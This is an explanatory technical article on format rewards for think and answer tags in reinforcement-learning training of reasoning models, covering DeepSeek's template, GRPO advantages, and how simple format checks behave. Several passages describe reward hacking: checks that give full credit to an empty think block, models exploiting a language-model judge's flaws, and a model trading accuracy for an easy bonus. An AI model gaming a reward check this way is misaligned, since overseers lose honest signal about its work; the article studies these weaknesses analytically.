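# Format Rewards for Thinking and Answer Tags in Reasoning Training

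## The tags, the prompt template and the two rewards

A format reward is a bonus that a language model receives during training for laying out its response in a prescribed way, regardless of its content. In the most common version, the model receives it for writing its reasoning between "think" tags and its result between "answer" tags. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the practice standard in January 2025, when it published the recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to work through mathematics, coding and logic problems by trial and error, without worked examples to imitate. Many teams copied the recipe, including the format reward. Others left the reward out and reported that they did not need it, and some concluded that it was harmful.

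### Base models, checked answers and zero RL

The recipe starts from a base model, which is a network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, but not yet trained to follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, because both are plausible continuations. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with no surrounding text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, answered least often. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time, which is odd for base models.

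In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, something scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. When a question has a definite answer, code can do the scoring. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model adding up the prime numbers below 20. The code extracts the final number from the response, compares it with the correct total of 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming tasks, the code runs the model's function against test cases instead. Lambert summarises the procedure as a loop of sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. Because the code checks only the result, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation.

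Before 2025, reinforcement learning usually followed a stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses that someone else has written. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines zero RL as reinforcement learning that starts directly from the base model, without that stage. The name and most of the interest come from R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

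Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces now and then. Liu and colleagues point out that if a base model never samples a correct answer to a question, it gets no reward signal from which to improve. Zero RL therefore uses the prompt template to get a model that continues text to attempt answers from the first step.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero template

A prompt template is the fixed text that surrounds every question. DeepSeek's begins with a short description of a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant first thinks through the reasoning "in the mind" and then gives the user the answer. The reasoning goes inside think tags and the answer inside answer tags. The template then shows this pattern once, with placeholder words for the reasoning and the answer. It ends with the label "User", the question, and the label "Assistant"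 followed by a colon, and the model continues from there.

The template suits a base model because the most likely continuation of such a text is a reply from the assistant in the layout the template describes. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out advice on how to reason so that they could watch what the model developed by itself.

Take the question "Calculate 2 + 2 × 6". A response in the requested layout could look like this (the real tags use ordinary angle brackets):

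> ‹think› Multiplication comes before addition. 2 × 6 = 12, and 2 + 12 = 14. ‹/think› ‹answer› 14 ‹/answer›

Two checks then score the response. The accuracy reward depends on whether 14 is the right answer, and the format reward depends on whether the tags are in place. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight. A response with perfect tags around the answer 24 would earn only the format reward. A response containing just the number 14, with no tags, would not earn the format reward, but it might still earn the accuracy reward, depending on how the checking code finds the answer.

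Later projects have reused this template with small changes. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), for instance, adds an instruction to summarise the thinking before stating the conclusion, and gives a format reward of 1 or 0 alongside the accuracy reward.

### Four things that "using the tags" can mean

The statement that a model "uses think tags" can refer to any of four design decisions, and a team can make most of them independently.

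One decision is whether to ask for the tags in the prompt, as DeepSeek's template does. Asking only changes what the model is likely to write and involves no reward.

Another choice is whether to end the prompt with the opening think tag, so that the model's output starts inside the think block. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model on puzzles about truth-telling knights and lying knaves, recommends this because it makes the instructions much easier for a base model to follow. The model then only has to close the block. DeepSeek's published template doesn't end with the tag, but the version that Liu and colleagues tested as the "R1 template" does, so two slightly different prompts go by the same name. The practice continues in *SortedRL* (2026), where a logic-puzzle prompt both asks for the tags and supplies the opening one.

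The answer extractor is the code that finds the final answer in a response so that it can be checked. It can read the text between the answer tags or look for another marker. Lambert lists a box in the typesetting language LaTeX, the phrase "The answer is:", and a row of hash marks. If the extractor reads only the answer tags, a correct response without them scores zero for accuracy, so the accuracy reward encourages the model to use the tags even without a separate format reward.

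The last decision is whether to reward the tags themselves, and only this one creates a format reward. The size of the reward varies a good deal. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), which trains models to reassemble the shuffled pieces of an image, reads the answer from the answer tags and separately gives 0.5 for the correct layout. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives only 0.1, against 1 for a correct answer. Its scoring code checks the answer only if the layout has passed, so a correct answer in the wrong layout loses both rewards, or 1.1 points. Xie and colleagues also check the layout first, and their format score is 1 for a correct layout and −1 for an incorrect one.

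*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly that these decisions can be made separately. Its prompt asks for both pairs of tags and ends with the opening think tag. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with no separate reward for layout. The model still has some incentive to write the tags, because the extractor reads the answer from between the answer tags.

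### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A reward is just a number attached to a finished response. The training algorithm has to convert it into changes to the model, and DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops the second network and compares the model's responses with each other. One round goes as follows:

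1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. For R1-Zero the group had 16 members, and each training step covered 32 questions, which makes 512 responses.
2. The checking code gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm works out each response's advantage, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A cap limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a response's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

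For a group of $G$ responses, let $\mu$ be the average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. A response with reward $r_i$ then has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token in the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives the same advantage, as Lambert explains. The algorithm has no means of crediting the one good step in a long solution. It pushes up the reasoning, the tags and any filler together.

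In *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, a lesson in an online course from the AI company Hugging Face, Yamani works through an example with eight answers to 2 + 2 × 6. A simpler version uses four answers. Suppose the model answers 14, 16, 10 and 14, and only accuracy counts. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.577.

| Final answer | Accuracy reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
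|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.87 |
| 16 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| 14 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.87 |

The answer 10 is further from the correct answer than 16, but both get the same accuracy reward. If only one of the four responses had been right, the mean would fall to 0.25, the correct response would get an advantage of +1.5, and each wrong one would get −0.5. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that question unless another reward, such as a format bonus, differs between the responses.

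The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing the summed squared deviations by three, one less than the group size, gives the standard deviation of 0.577. Dividing by four gives 0.5, and the advantages become +1 and −1. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, and adds a small constant to the advantage's denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical.

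Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. Liu and colleagues object that dividing gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and they propose a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the mean. Lambert replies that this variant gives less weight to hard questions the model solves once in many attempts, which may be the ones worth learning from. The *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for a software library that implements GRPO, describes a compromise option that keeps the group's own mean but takes the standard deviation over the whole batch of questions. Many format-reward experiments use other algorithms. Hu and colleagues used PPO, and Xie and colleagues used a modified version of REINFORCE++.

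### What the model already knows at the start

How much a model can still learn from a format reward depends on its earlier training. A base model has only been pretrained. An instruction-tuned model has also learned from examples of requests and good replies, so it will usually try to follow a layout described in the prompt. A distilled model has learned by imitating the written-out reasoning of a stronger model. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, an overview by Sebastian Raschka, describes how DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on data from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, with no reinforcement learning for reasoning. Other teams have since run reinforcement learning on these distilled models. A model that has already imitated thousands of tagged responses should need little further training to write the tags.

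Base models also differ more than their shared name suggests. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 mathematics models were pretrained on questions joined to their answers, which would make them partly instruction-tuned already. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the training data for DeepSeek's own base model included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models and found that complex prompts often made training unstable in those that followed instructions poorly, so they gave simpler prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models.

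A result from one model may not generalize to others. Xie and colleagues found nearly identical training curves whether they started from the base or the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, though the instruction-tuned version had slightly better test accuracy. Qwen base models already behave like tuned ones, so this finding may not hold for Llama. Even within the Qwen family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was an exception because it kept writing blocks of Python code that broke the required layout, and penalties did not fully stop this.

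### Three views of the bonus

Guo and colleagues consider the format reward useful because it keeps the reasoning separate from the answer and open to inspection. Hu and colleagues consider it unnecessary because their base models learned the layout from the accuracy reward alone. Zeng and colleagues consider rigid format rules harmful because they penalize correct answers in the wrong layout. Another view, which draws on *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), is that learning the format accounts for much of models' early improvement in training.

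## What a format check accepts and how the bonus changes training

In most projects, a few lines of code assign the format reward by looking for the tags and ignoring nearly everything else, so they accept more responses than one might expect. The size of the format reward also matters, but its effect is not always obvious because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

### Kinds of format check

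The simplest checks compare the response with a pattern and return 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Swift's *Reward Function*, a documentation page for a training framework, describes a check that looks for a think block followed by an answer block. The check in Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* requires only that the response begin with a think block and close it, and accepts any text after that.

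With an all-or-nothing check, the model gets no signal until some response has the whole layout right, a problem that partial credit avoids. Open-R1, Hugging Face's public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, includes partial-credit functions, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, adapted two of them to train a model on Boolean logic puzzles. One function gives 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, so a response missing only the closing think tag scores 0.75. Because the function only counts tags, a response scores the full 1 even if the four tags are out of order or all sit at the end with nothing between them.

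The other function finds the first stretch of the response that fits the layout and divides its length by the length of the whole response. If that stretch is 900 characters of a 1,000-character response, the reward is 0.9. If no stretch fits, the reward is 0. Zhao and colleagues gave each of the two functions a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

A graded score is a coarser form of partial credit. Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, gave 1 for the complete layout, 0.5 if one required part was missing, and 0 otherwise. They used the same scale for models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, where the code could check only the markers around the hidden steps and the answer.

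Other teams subtract points. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for both pairs of tags and applies an extra penalty if any text follows them. In its programming tasks, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives −0.25 to a response with no code and 0 to code that fails to run.

A reward function can also give the format bonus only to wrong answers. One in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer inside a valid answer tag, and 0 for everything else. The model still needs the tag to earn the full reward, because the function reads the answer from it.

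### Five responses and three checks

Programmers usually write the all-or-nothing check as a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* gives a typical one (again with the angle brackets altered):

`^‹think›\n.*?‹/think›\n‹answer›\n.*?‹/answer›$`

The first symbol marks the start of the response and the dollar sign marks the end, so the pattern has to cover the whole text. Each `\n` is a line break. `.*?` matches any text, but as little as possible, and can match nothing.

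The table applies this pattern and the two *SATQuest* functions to five made-up responses to "Calculate 2 + 2 × 6". Each tag and each piece of text is on its own line.

| Response | Think block | Answer block | Anchored pattern | Tag count | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 2 × 6 = 12, and 2 + 12 = 14. | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty thinking | (nothing) | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two answer blocks | 2 × 6 = 12, and 2 + 12 = 14. | 14, then another block with 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
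| Reasoning inside the answer block | Let me solve this. | 2 × 6 = 12, and 2 + 12 = 14. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Text after the last tag | 2 × 6 = 12, and 2 + 12 = 14. | 14, then "I hope this helps." outside the tags | 0 | 1 | 0.78 |

All three checks give full marks to an empty think block. The pattern does so because `.*?` can match nothing. Hugging Face's narrower check apparently does so on purpose, since Hugging Face's tests for it list an empty block among the valid examples. The same tests reject a second think block, a nested think block, and any text before the opening tag.

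Replacing `.*?` with a pattern that requires at least one character would be of limited help, because a single space or line break would still match. Some teams have added stricter checks to stop models from earning the bonus this way.

The response with two answer blocks passes the anchored pattern because the "any text" part of the pattern can match tags. The program first tries to end the answer at the first closing tag. The dollar sign requires the response to end there, and it doesn't, so the program extends the match to the last closing tag. The content of this single answer is then the number 14, a closing tag, an opening tag and the number 16. Anchoring the pattern at both ends keeps out text before and after the blocks, but not extra tags in the middle. The tag counter catches the extra tags because both answer tags occur twice.

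No check in the table penalizes reasoning in the answer block. Only the accuracy reward can discourage it, and whether it does depends on the answer extractor. If the code compares the whole block with "14", the response is marked wrong. An extractor that takes the last number in the block would mark it right, and the model would earn both rewards with nothing useful in its think block.

Because of the trailing remark, the response loses its whole format reward under the anchored pattern, 0.22 under the share-of-text function, and nothing under the tag counter. The share-of-text function would deduct much less for the same remark in a long response, because the remark would make up a smaller part of the text.

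### Which answer the extractor reads

When a response contains two answers, the accuracy reward depends on which one the extractor reads. In the example, an extractor that takes the first block returns 14, which is correct, while one that takes the last block returns 16, which is wrong.

If the grader reads only the first answer block, later blocks don't affect the reward unless the format check penalizes them, so a model that corrects a wrong answer in a later block gets no credit. Grading the last block instead would reward the correction. Accepting a response if any of its blocks is correct would be the worst choice, because the model could raise its score by listing guesses.

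DeepSeek's prompt template itself contains answer tags, first as an empty pair where it names them and then around placeholder words. If the extractor searches the prompt and response together and takes the first match, it always gets the empty pair, and every response is graded as wrong. Taking the last match, or searching only the response, avoids this.

Libraries use different rules to extract the answer. A recent version of Hugging Face's reward functions searches for it only after the last marker that closes the reasoning, so a number in an unfinished think block doesn't count. A letter-counting reward function from Oumi, another open-source training library, returns no answer if the response contains more than one boxed number.

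### When the chat template hides the tags

The check can also reject well-formed responses. In February 2025, Open-R1 team member lewtun reported in *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models* that DeepSeek's distilled models didn't seem to follow the format reward, although Qwen and Llama models picked it up almost immediately. The distilled models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's tagged responses, so the format should have been easiest for them to learn.

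The cause was the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the single text a model reads. DeepSeek's template writes the opening think tag at the end of the prompt, so when lewtun asked a distilled model for 1 + 1, the output contained the reasoning, the closing tag and the solution, but no opening tag. The template caused a second problem when lewtun passed the finished conversation back through it, because it deleted everything up to and including the closing tag and left only the solution.

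A later post in the thread adds that Open-R1's check covers only the model's output, not the prompt, so a pattern that begins with the opening tag is unlikely to match. The check also required answer tags, which the distilled models don't naturally write.

The fix suggested in the thread puts the opening tag back at the front of the output before running the check. The revised check looks only for a think block, and it sets an option that lets the dollar sign match at the end of any line, not just the end of the response. It accepts a solution that starts on a new line after the closing tag, which is how the distilled models write. With the same option, the Fireworks pattern would accept the table's "I hope this helps." example. Open-R1 later let users supply their own template, and lewtun concluded that distilled models probably don't need the format reward.

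This kind of bug is easy to miss. If every response gets a format reward of 0, the format reward doesn't change how they compare, so GRPO trains on accuracy alone. In a recipe that checks the answer only if the layout passes, the accuracy reward would also be 0 and the model would learn nothing.

A format reward stuck at 0 isn't always caused by a bug, though. Someone else in the thread trained SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small Hugging Face model, with and without a warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually. The model learned both rewards with the warm-up, but without it accuracy improved sooner and the format reward stayed at 0. These are informal runs on one model, but they fit the weakness of all-or-nothing checks, since a model that stops producing the layout early on has no compliant responses left to reinforce.

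### When every answer is wrong

Suppose the check works, and the total reward for a response is

$$r_i = a_i + w f_i$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy reward (1 or 0), $f_i$ is the format reward (1 or 0) and $w$ is the weight of the bonus. DeepSeek used a weight of 1, and *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* used 0.1. One would expect the bonus to matter ten times less at the lower weight.

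Take a hard question on which all four responses are wrong and only one has the tags. The rewards are $w, 0, 0, 0$, with a mean of $w/4$. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(3w/4)^2 + 3(w/4)^2}{4}} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{4}\,w \approx 0.433\,w$$

and the advantages are

$$A_{\text{tags}} = \frac{0.75\,w}{0.433\,w} \approx 1.73, \qquad A_{\text{no tags}} = \frac{-0.25\,w}{0.433\,w} \approx -0.58$$

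The bonus's weight cancels out, so a bonus of 0.1 pushes the model towards the tags exactly as hard as a bonus of 1 or 100. The advantages also match those of a single correct answer among four when only accuracy counts, so the update reinforces a wrong answer with tags as strongly as it would a correct one.

These figures use the population standard deviation, which here means dividing by four. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the general formula under this convention for groups of zeros and ones. The training code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* divides by three instead, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. The weight cancels either way, unless the bonus is so small that the standard deviation is comparable to the constant in the denominator, which is one millionth in that code.

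Larger groups make the effect stronger. If only one of $G$ responses has the tags, the population formula gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.87 for the groups of 16 that DeepSeek used. Even a base model that rarely produces the layout gets a strong push towards it once one response in a group complies.

Partial credit can turn trivial differences into equally large updates. Suppose all four answers are wrong, but three responses earn full marks from both *SATQuest* functions and the fourth adds "I hope this helps." as in the table. With Zhao and colleagues' weights, the first three each get a reward of 0.1 and the fourth gets 0.089. After the division, which Zhao and colleagues kept on, the first three each get +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73.

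*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about quality scores. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 are spread ten times as widely as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but dividing by the spread gives both sets the same advantages. In the paper's experiment, leaving out the division led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. The paper also notes that dividing is often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards.

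*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found that models trained with another language model as the judge began to exploit the judge's flaws only on hard prompts, where group normalization makes each reward worth more. Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced each kind of faulty response and how often the judge accepted it. The two rates combined predicted which flaw the model would exploit first in all 12 main runs where exploitation began, while the judge's error rate alone did so in 6. A rule-based format check accepts an empty think block every time, so if the finding carries over, the main thing to measure before training is how often the model leaves the block empty.

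### When some answers are right

The weight of the format bonus matters when accuracy also varies within the group. Suppose the group has four responses, one for each combination of right or wrong and tagged or untagged, and the extractor can find an answer without tags.

| Response | Reward at w = 1 | Advantage | Reward at w = 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with tags | 2 | +1.41 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
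| Right, no tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, with tags | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, no tags | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.09 |

At a weight of 1, a correct answer without tags and a wrong answer with tags earn the same reward, so training neither reinforces nor discourages either one. At 0.1, correctness determines most of the difference in reward. A low weight therefore protects accuracy on questions the model sometimes gets right, but not on questions it always gets wrong.

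Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the weight of the format bonus always affects the size of the advantage. In the group where every answer is wrong, the tagged response would get an advantage of 0.75 at a weight of 1 and 0.075 at a weight of 0.1. Without the division, the model may never learn the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this in *GDPO* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external tools, with tags around the reasoning, the tool calls and the final response. Before training, 4.7% of its responses had the correct format. Averaged over five runs, standard GRPO raised this to 76.3%, while GRPO without the division lowered it to 0%. Average accuracy was similar, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it.

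Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The scale of the rewards may also have contributed. The correctness reward in that task ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division the format reward was comparatively small. The result shows that a bonus can be too weak to teach the layout, but a recipe with a 0-or-1 accuracy reward might not have the same problem.

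### When every response complies

Once all responses in a group have the tags, each reward contains the same extra $w$. This raises the mean by $w$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages are the same as with the accuracy reward alone. The bonus affects training only while some responses in a group have the tags and others don't, which for most models happens early in training.

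*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) makes the common complaint that the format reward saturates early, dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward. Under GRPO, the bonus can dilute the accuracy reward only when some responses in a group earn it and others don't, because a bonus that every response earns cancels out when rewards are compared within the group. Suppose three of four responses have the tags, and the only correct response is one of those three. With accuracy alone, the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. With a format bonus of 1, the correct response gets +1.41, the two wrong responses with tags get 0, and the wrong response without tags gets −1.41. The model still learns from the correct response, but it no longer learns to avoid the wrong responses that have the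 tags.

Compliance may also stop short of 100%. In *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a user of Hugging Face's forum described a small run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in which the average format reward rose quickly and then stuck at about 0.96. The user suspected that when all four responses in a group comply, the format reward gives no advantage, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model still pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. On this account, when a response breaks the layout, the advantage returns and the model relearns the layout.

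This is plausible because if each response independently complies 96% of the time, all four comply in about 85% of groups, and those groups give no format signal. But responses that hit the length limit before closing their tags could also cause the plateau, and the user hadn't tested either explanation.

Both *GDPO* and the visual classification work propose normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses and two rewards. Under GRPO, when one response satisfies neither reward, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it satisfies both rewards or only one. Separate normalization raises the advantage for satisfying both to 1.41 and leaves the advantage for satisfying one at 0.71.

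Separate normalization also restores the effect of the weight, because the weight multiplies the format advantage after the division. In the group where every answer is wrong, the one tagged response would get a format advantage of 1.73 times $w$, or 0.17 at a weight of 0.1, before a final rescaling across the whole batch. In the tool-calling experiment, this method raised format compliance from 76.3% to 80.7% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. The gains were smaller on the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, at 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points.

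### The incentive to play safe

A format reward can also change how the model answers, if some ways of answering are more likely to break the layout. For example, a long response has more chances to repeat a tag, leave one unclosed or hit the length limit.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. A short reply is right 15% of the time and never breaks the layout. A long reply breaks the layout 30% of the time, and when it doesn't, it is right 40% of the time. As in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, a response in the wrong layout earns nothing, whatever its answer. The expected rewards are

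$$\text{short: } 0.15 + w \qquad\qquad \text{long: } 0.7 \times (0.4 + w) = 0.28 + 0.7\,w$$

| Weight of the bonus | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

At a weight of 1, the short reply gets a higher reward, even though the long one produces nearly twice as many correct, well-formed answers. The long reply gets a higher reward at 0.1, and the rewards are equal at a weight of about 0.43.

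The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the long reply broke the layout only 10% of the time, the weight would have to exceed 2.1 before the short reply earned more. The incentive to write short replies therefore fades as the model gets better at the format, provided it hasn't stopped writing long ones by then. The incentive also weakens if a correct answer still counts when the layout is broken. If long replies are right 40% of the time whether or not the layout is broken, they would earn 1.10 at a weight of 1, slightly less than the short reply.

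Expected rewards are also only a rough guide to what GRPO does. In a group of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one the same advantage whatever the margin, so the weight has no effect. If one response is short and the other long, the short one scores higher in 36% of cases and the long one in 24% at either weight, so GRPO would favor the short response even at 0.1. Larger groups follow the expected rewards more closely because they usually contain a correct answer. With eight short and eight long responses, about 98% of groups would have at least one that is both correct and well formed.

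Liu, Dong and colleagues observed a comparable trade-off with a different easy reward, a bonus of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained a small distilled model with equal weights for length and correctness. Within about 100 steps, its length reward reached the maximum and its correctness reward dropped. On a larger distilled model trained with GRPO, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. A format reward probably reduces accuracy less than a length bonus does, because tags do not directly restrict the reasoning as a length limit does.

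Giving the length bonus only for correct answers worked better than lowering its weight. AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with separate normalization, though more responses ran over the limit. Applying the same condition to a format reward would remove the incentive to settle for the bonus without a correct answer, but it would also remove the signal that teaches a model to use the tags on questions it can't yet solve.

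## The case for rewarding the tags

Supporters value the format reward mainly because it makes the reasoning easy to separate from the answer. Code has to find the final answer, later training stages may need the reasoning on its own, and users usually want only the answer. Some also argue that the reward helps training directly, by giving the model something to learn from before it gets any answer right or by teaching it when to stop.

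### DeepSeek's reward and reasons

*DeepSeek-R1* defines R1-Zero's reward as a simple sum:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The paper gives the accuracy and format rewards the same weight, although some secondary accounts give the format reward a weight of 0.1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, also weights them equally. Both versions justify the format reward by saying that it marks off the model's thought process, which makes that process easier to interpret and analyze later, and neither claims that the format reward raises accuracy.

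It is unclear whether R1-Zero earned the format reward for a response with think tags but no answer tags. The prompt template asks for both pairs, but the description of the format reward mentions only the think tags. For mathematics, the description of the accuracy reward gives a box as an example of where the answer might go. Projects that require all four tags may therefore be stricter than the original.

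DeepSeek limited its constraints to structure so that it could observe how the model developed by itself. Rewarding the model for reflecting or checking an answer would have made it hard to tell whether these habits were its own. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would restrict what the model could discover. It also avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit such scorers in large training runs, and because retraining the scorers takes a lot of computation. A fixed rule about tags needs no neural scorer or retraining, although a model can exploit a rule too.

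In the introductions to both versions, DeepSeek states that the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Taken literally, this contradicts the equation above, in which layout accounts for half of the maximum reward. DeepSeek presumably meant that the reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning.

Some later projects use tags to prescribe the content of the reasoning. *Mental-R1* (2026), which trains models to assess mental health, requires a fixed series of reasoning stages inside the think block, and each stage must have its own tags and contain some text. This gives up the freedom that DeepSeek wanted to preserve.

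### The format reward in R1's second stage

R1 went through two stages of reinforcement learning, with supervised fine-tuning before each. In the second stage, the format reward applies to two kinds of data. For mathematics, coding and logic, DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's sum of accuracy and format. For general requests, such as writing or role-play, there is usually no correct answer to check, so a reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people prefer) takes the place of the accuracy check:

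$$R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the general requests came in only for the last 400.

Several parts of R1's training depend on knowing where the reasoning ends. The helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the harmlessness reward model scores both the reasoning and the summary. Another reward encourages the model to keep to one language by measuring the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek also used R1-Zero's reasoning to prepare training examples for R1. R1-Zero's summaries gave only the final answer, so DeepSeek put the reasoning into a prompt and had another model write a readable solution from it.

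These uses make DeepSeek's mention of "subsequent analysis" more concrete and are a good argument for having a reliable boundary, but a weaker one for still rewarding the tags in the second stage. By then the model had learned from about 800,000 examples, so it probably wrote the tags almost every time, and the bonus would have had little effect.

### Finding the answer

The most common practical argument is that the accuracy reward's reliability depends on the code that finds the answer. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, gives this reason for its format rules. A response must begin with a think tag and contain exactly one think block. After the block, a math response must put its answer in a box, and a programming response must include a marked block of code.

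A response that breaks any of these rules scores 0, and Mistral doesn't grade it further. One that follows them gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct. (Smaller adjustments for length and language come on top.)

The boundary between thinking and answer can matter when grading code. Mistral's grader runs the first code block in the answer section. A model may write several drafts while working through a problem, and without the boundary the grader could run an early draft that the model later discarded.

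Systems that grade more than the final answer depend even more on the layout. *GlobalRAG* (2025) trains models to answer questions that require several searches, and it rewards the plan as well as the answer. It calls its format reward a "front-door constraint" because the other rewards need output that code can parse. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* also uses tags to make outputs easier to parse for rewards and easier to interpret.

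This argument supports using a predictable layout, but it doesn't show that the layout needs its own reward. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) says the instruction in the prompt, not the reward, makes extraction more reliable. It still includes a format reward to keep responses parseable, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for accuracy. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) removes the tags and grades the last boxed expression, so its accuracy reward doesn't depend on the tags. It uses a format reward for a different purpose.

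### A signal before any answer is correct

Rewarding the tags is meant to get a model to reason step by step without first showing it worked examples. When every response to a question is wrong, the accuracy reward gives them all the same score, but a format reward can still score them differently. *Structure Over Scale* gives 0.375 for closing the think block and 0.375 for writing something after it, and subtracts points for faults such as missing tags or an empty block.

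*OThink-SRR1* (2026) applies the same idea to models that search for information. A malformed response earns nothing, while any well-formed attempt earns a base reward. The model earns a bonus if the last document it retrieved contains the correct answer, and another if its condensed version of the document keeps that answer. These bonuses are probably the more useful signal for a model that can't yet answer the question, because they reward progress on the task itself, while the base reward can teach only the layout.

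Magistral's recipe also gets a signal from these questions. Mistral removes groups in which every response has the same reward, but a group of wrong answers stays in if only some of them follow the format. Mistral also keeps this signal small. It subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the spread across a larger batch, so the weight of 0.1 doesn't cancel out as it does in standard GRPO. Take two groups of four responses:

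| Group | Rewards | Best response, minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, one well formed | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.075 |
| All well formed, one correct | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.675 |

Within the same batch, the push towards the correct answer is nine times as strong as the push towards the layout.

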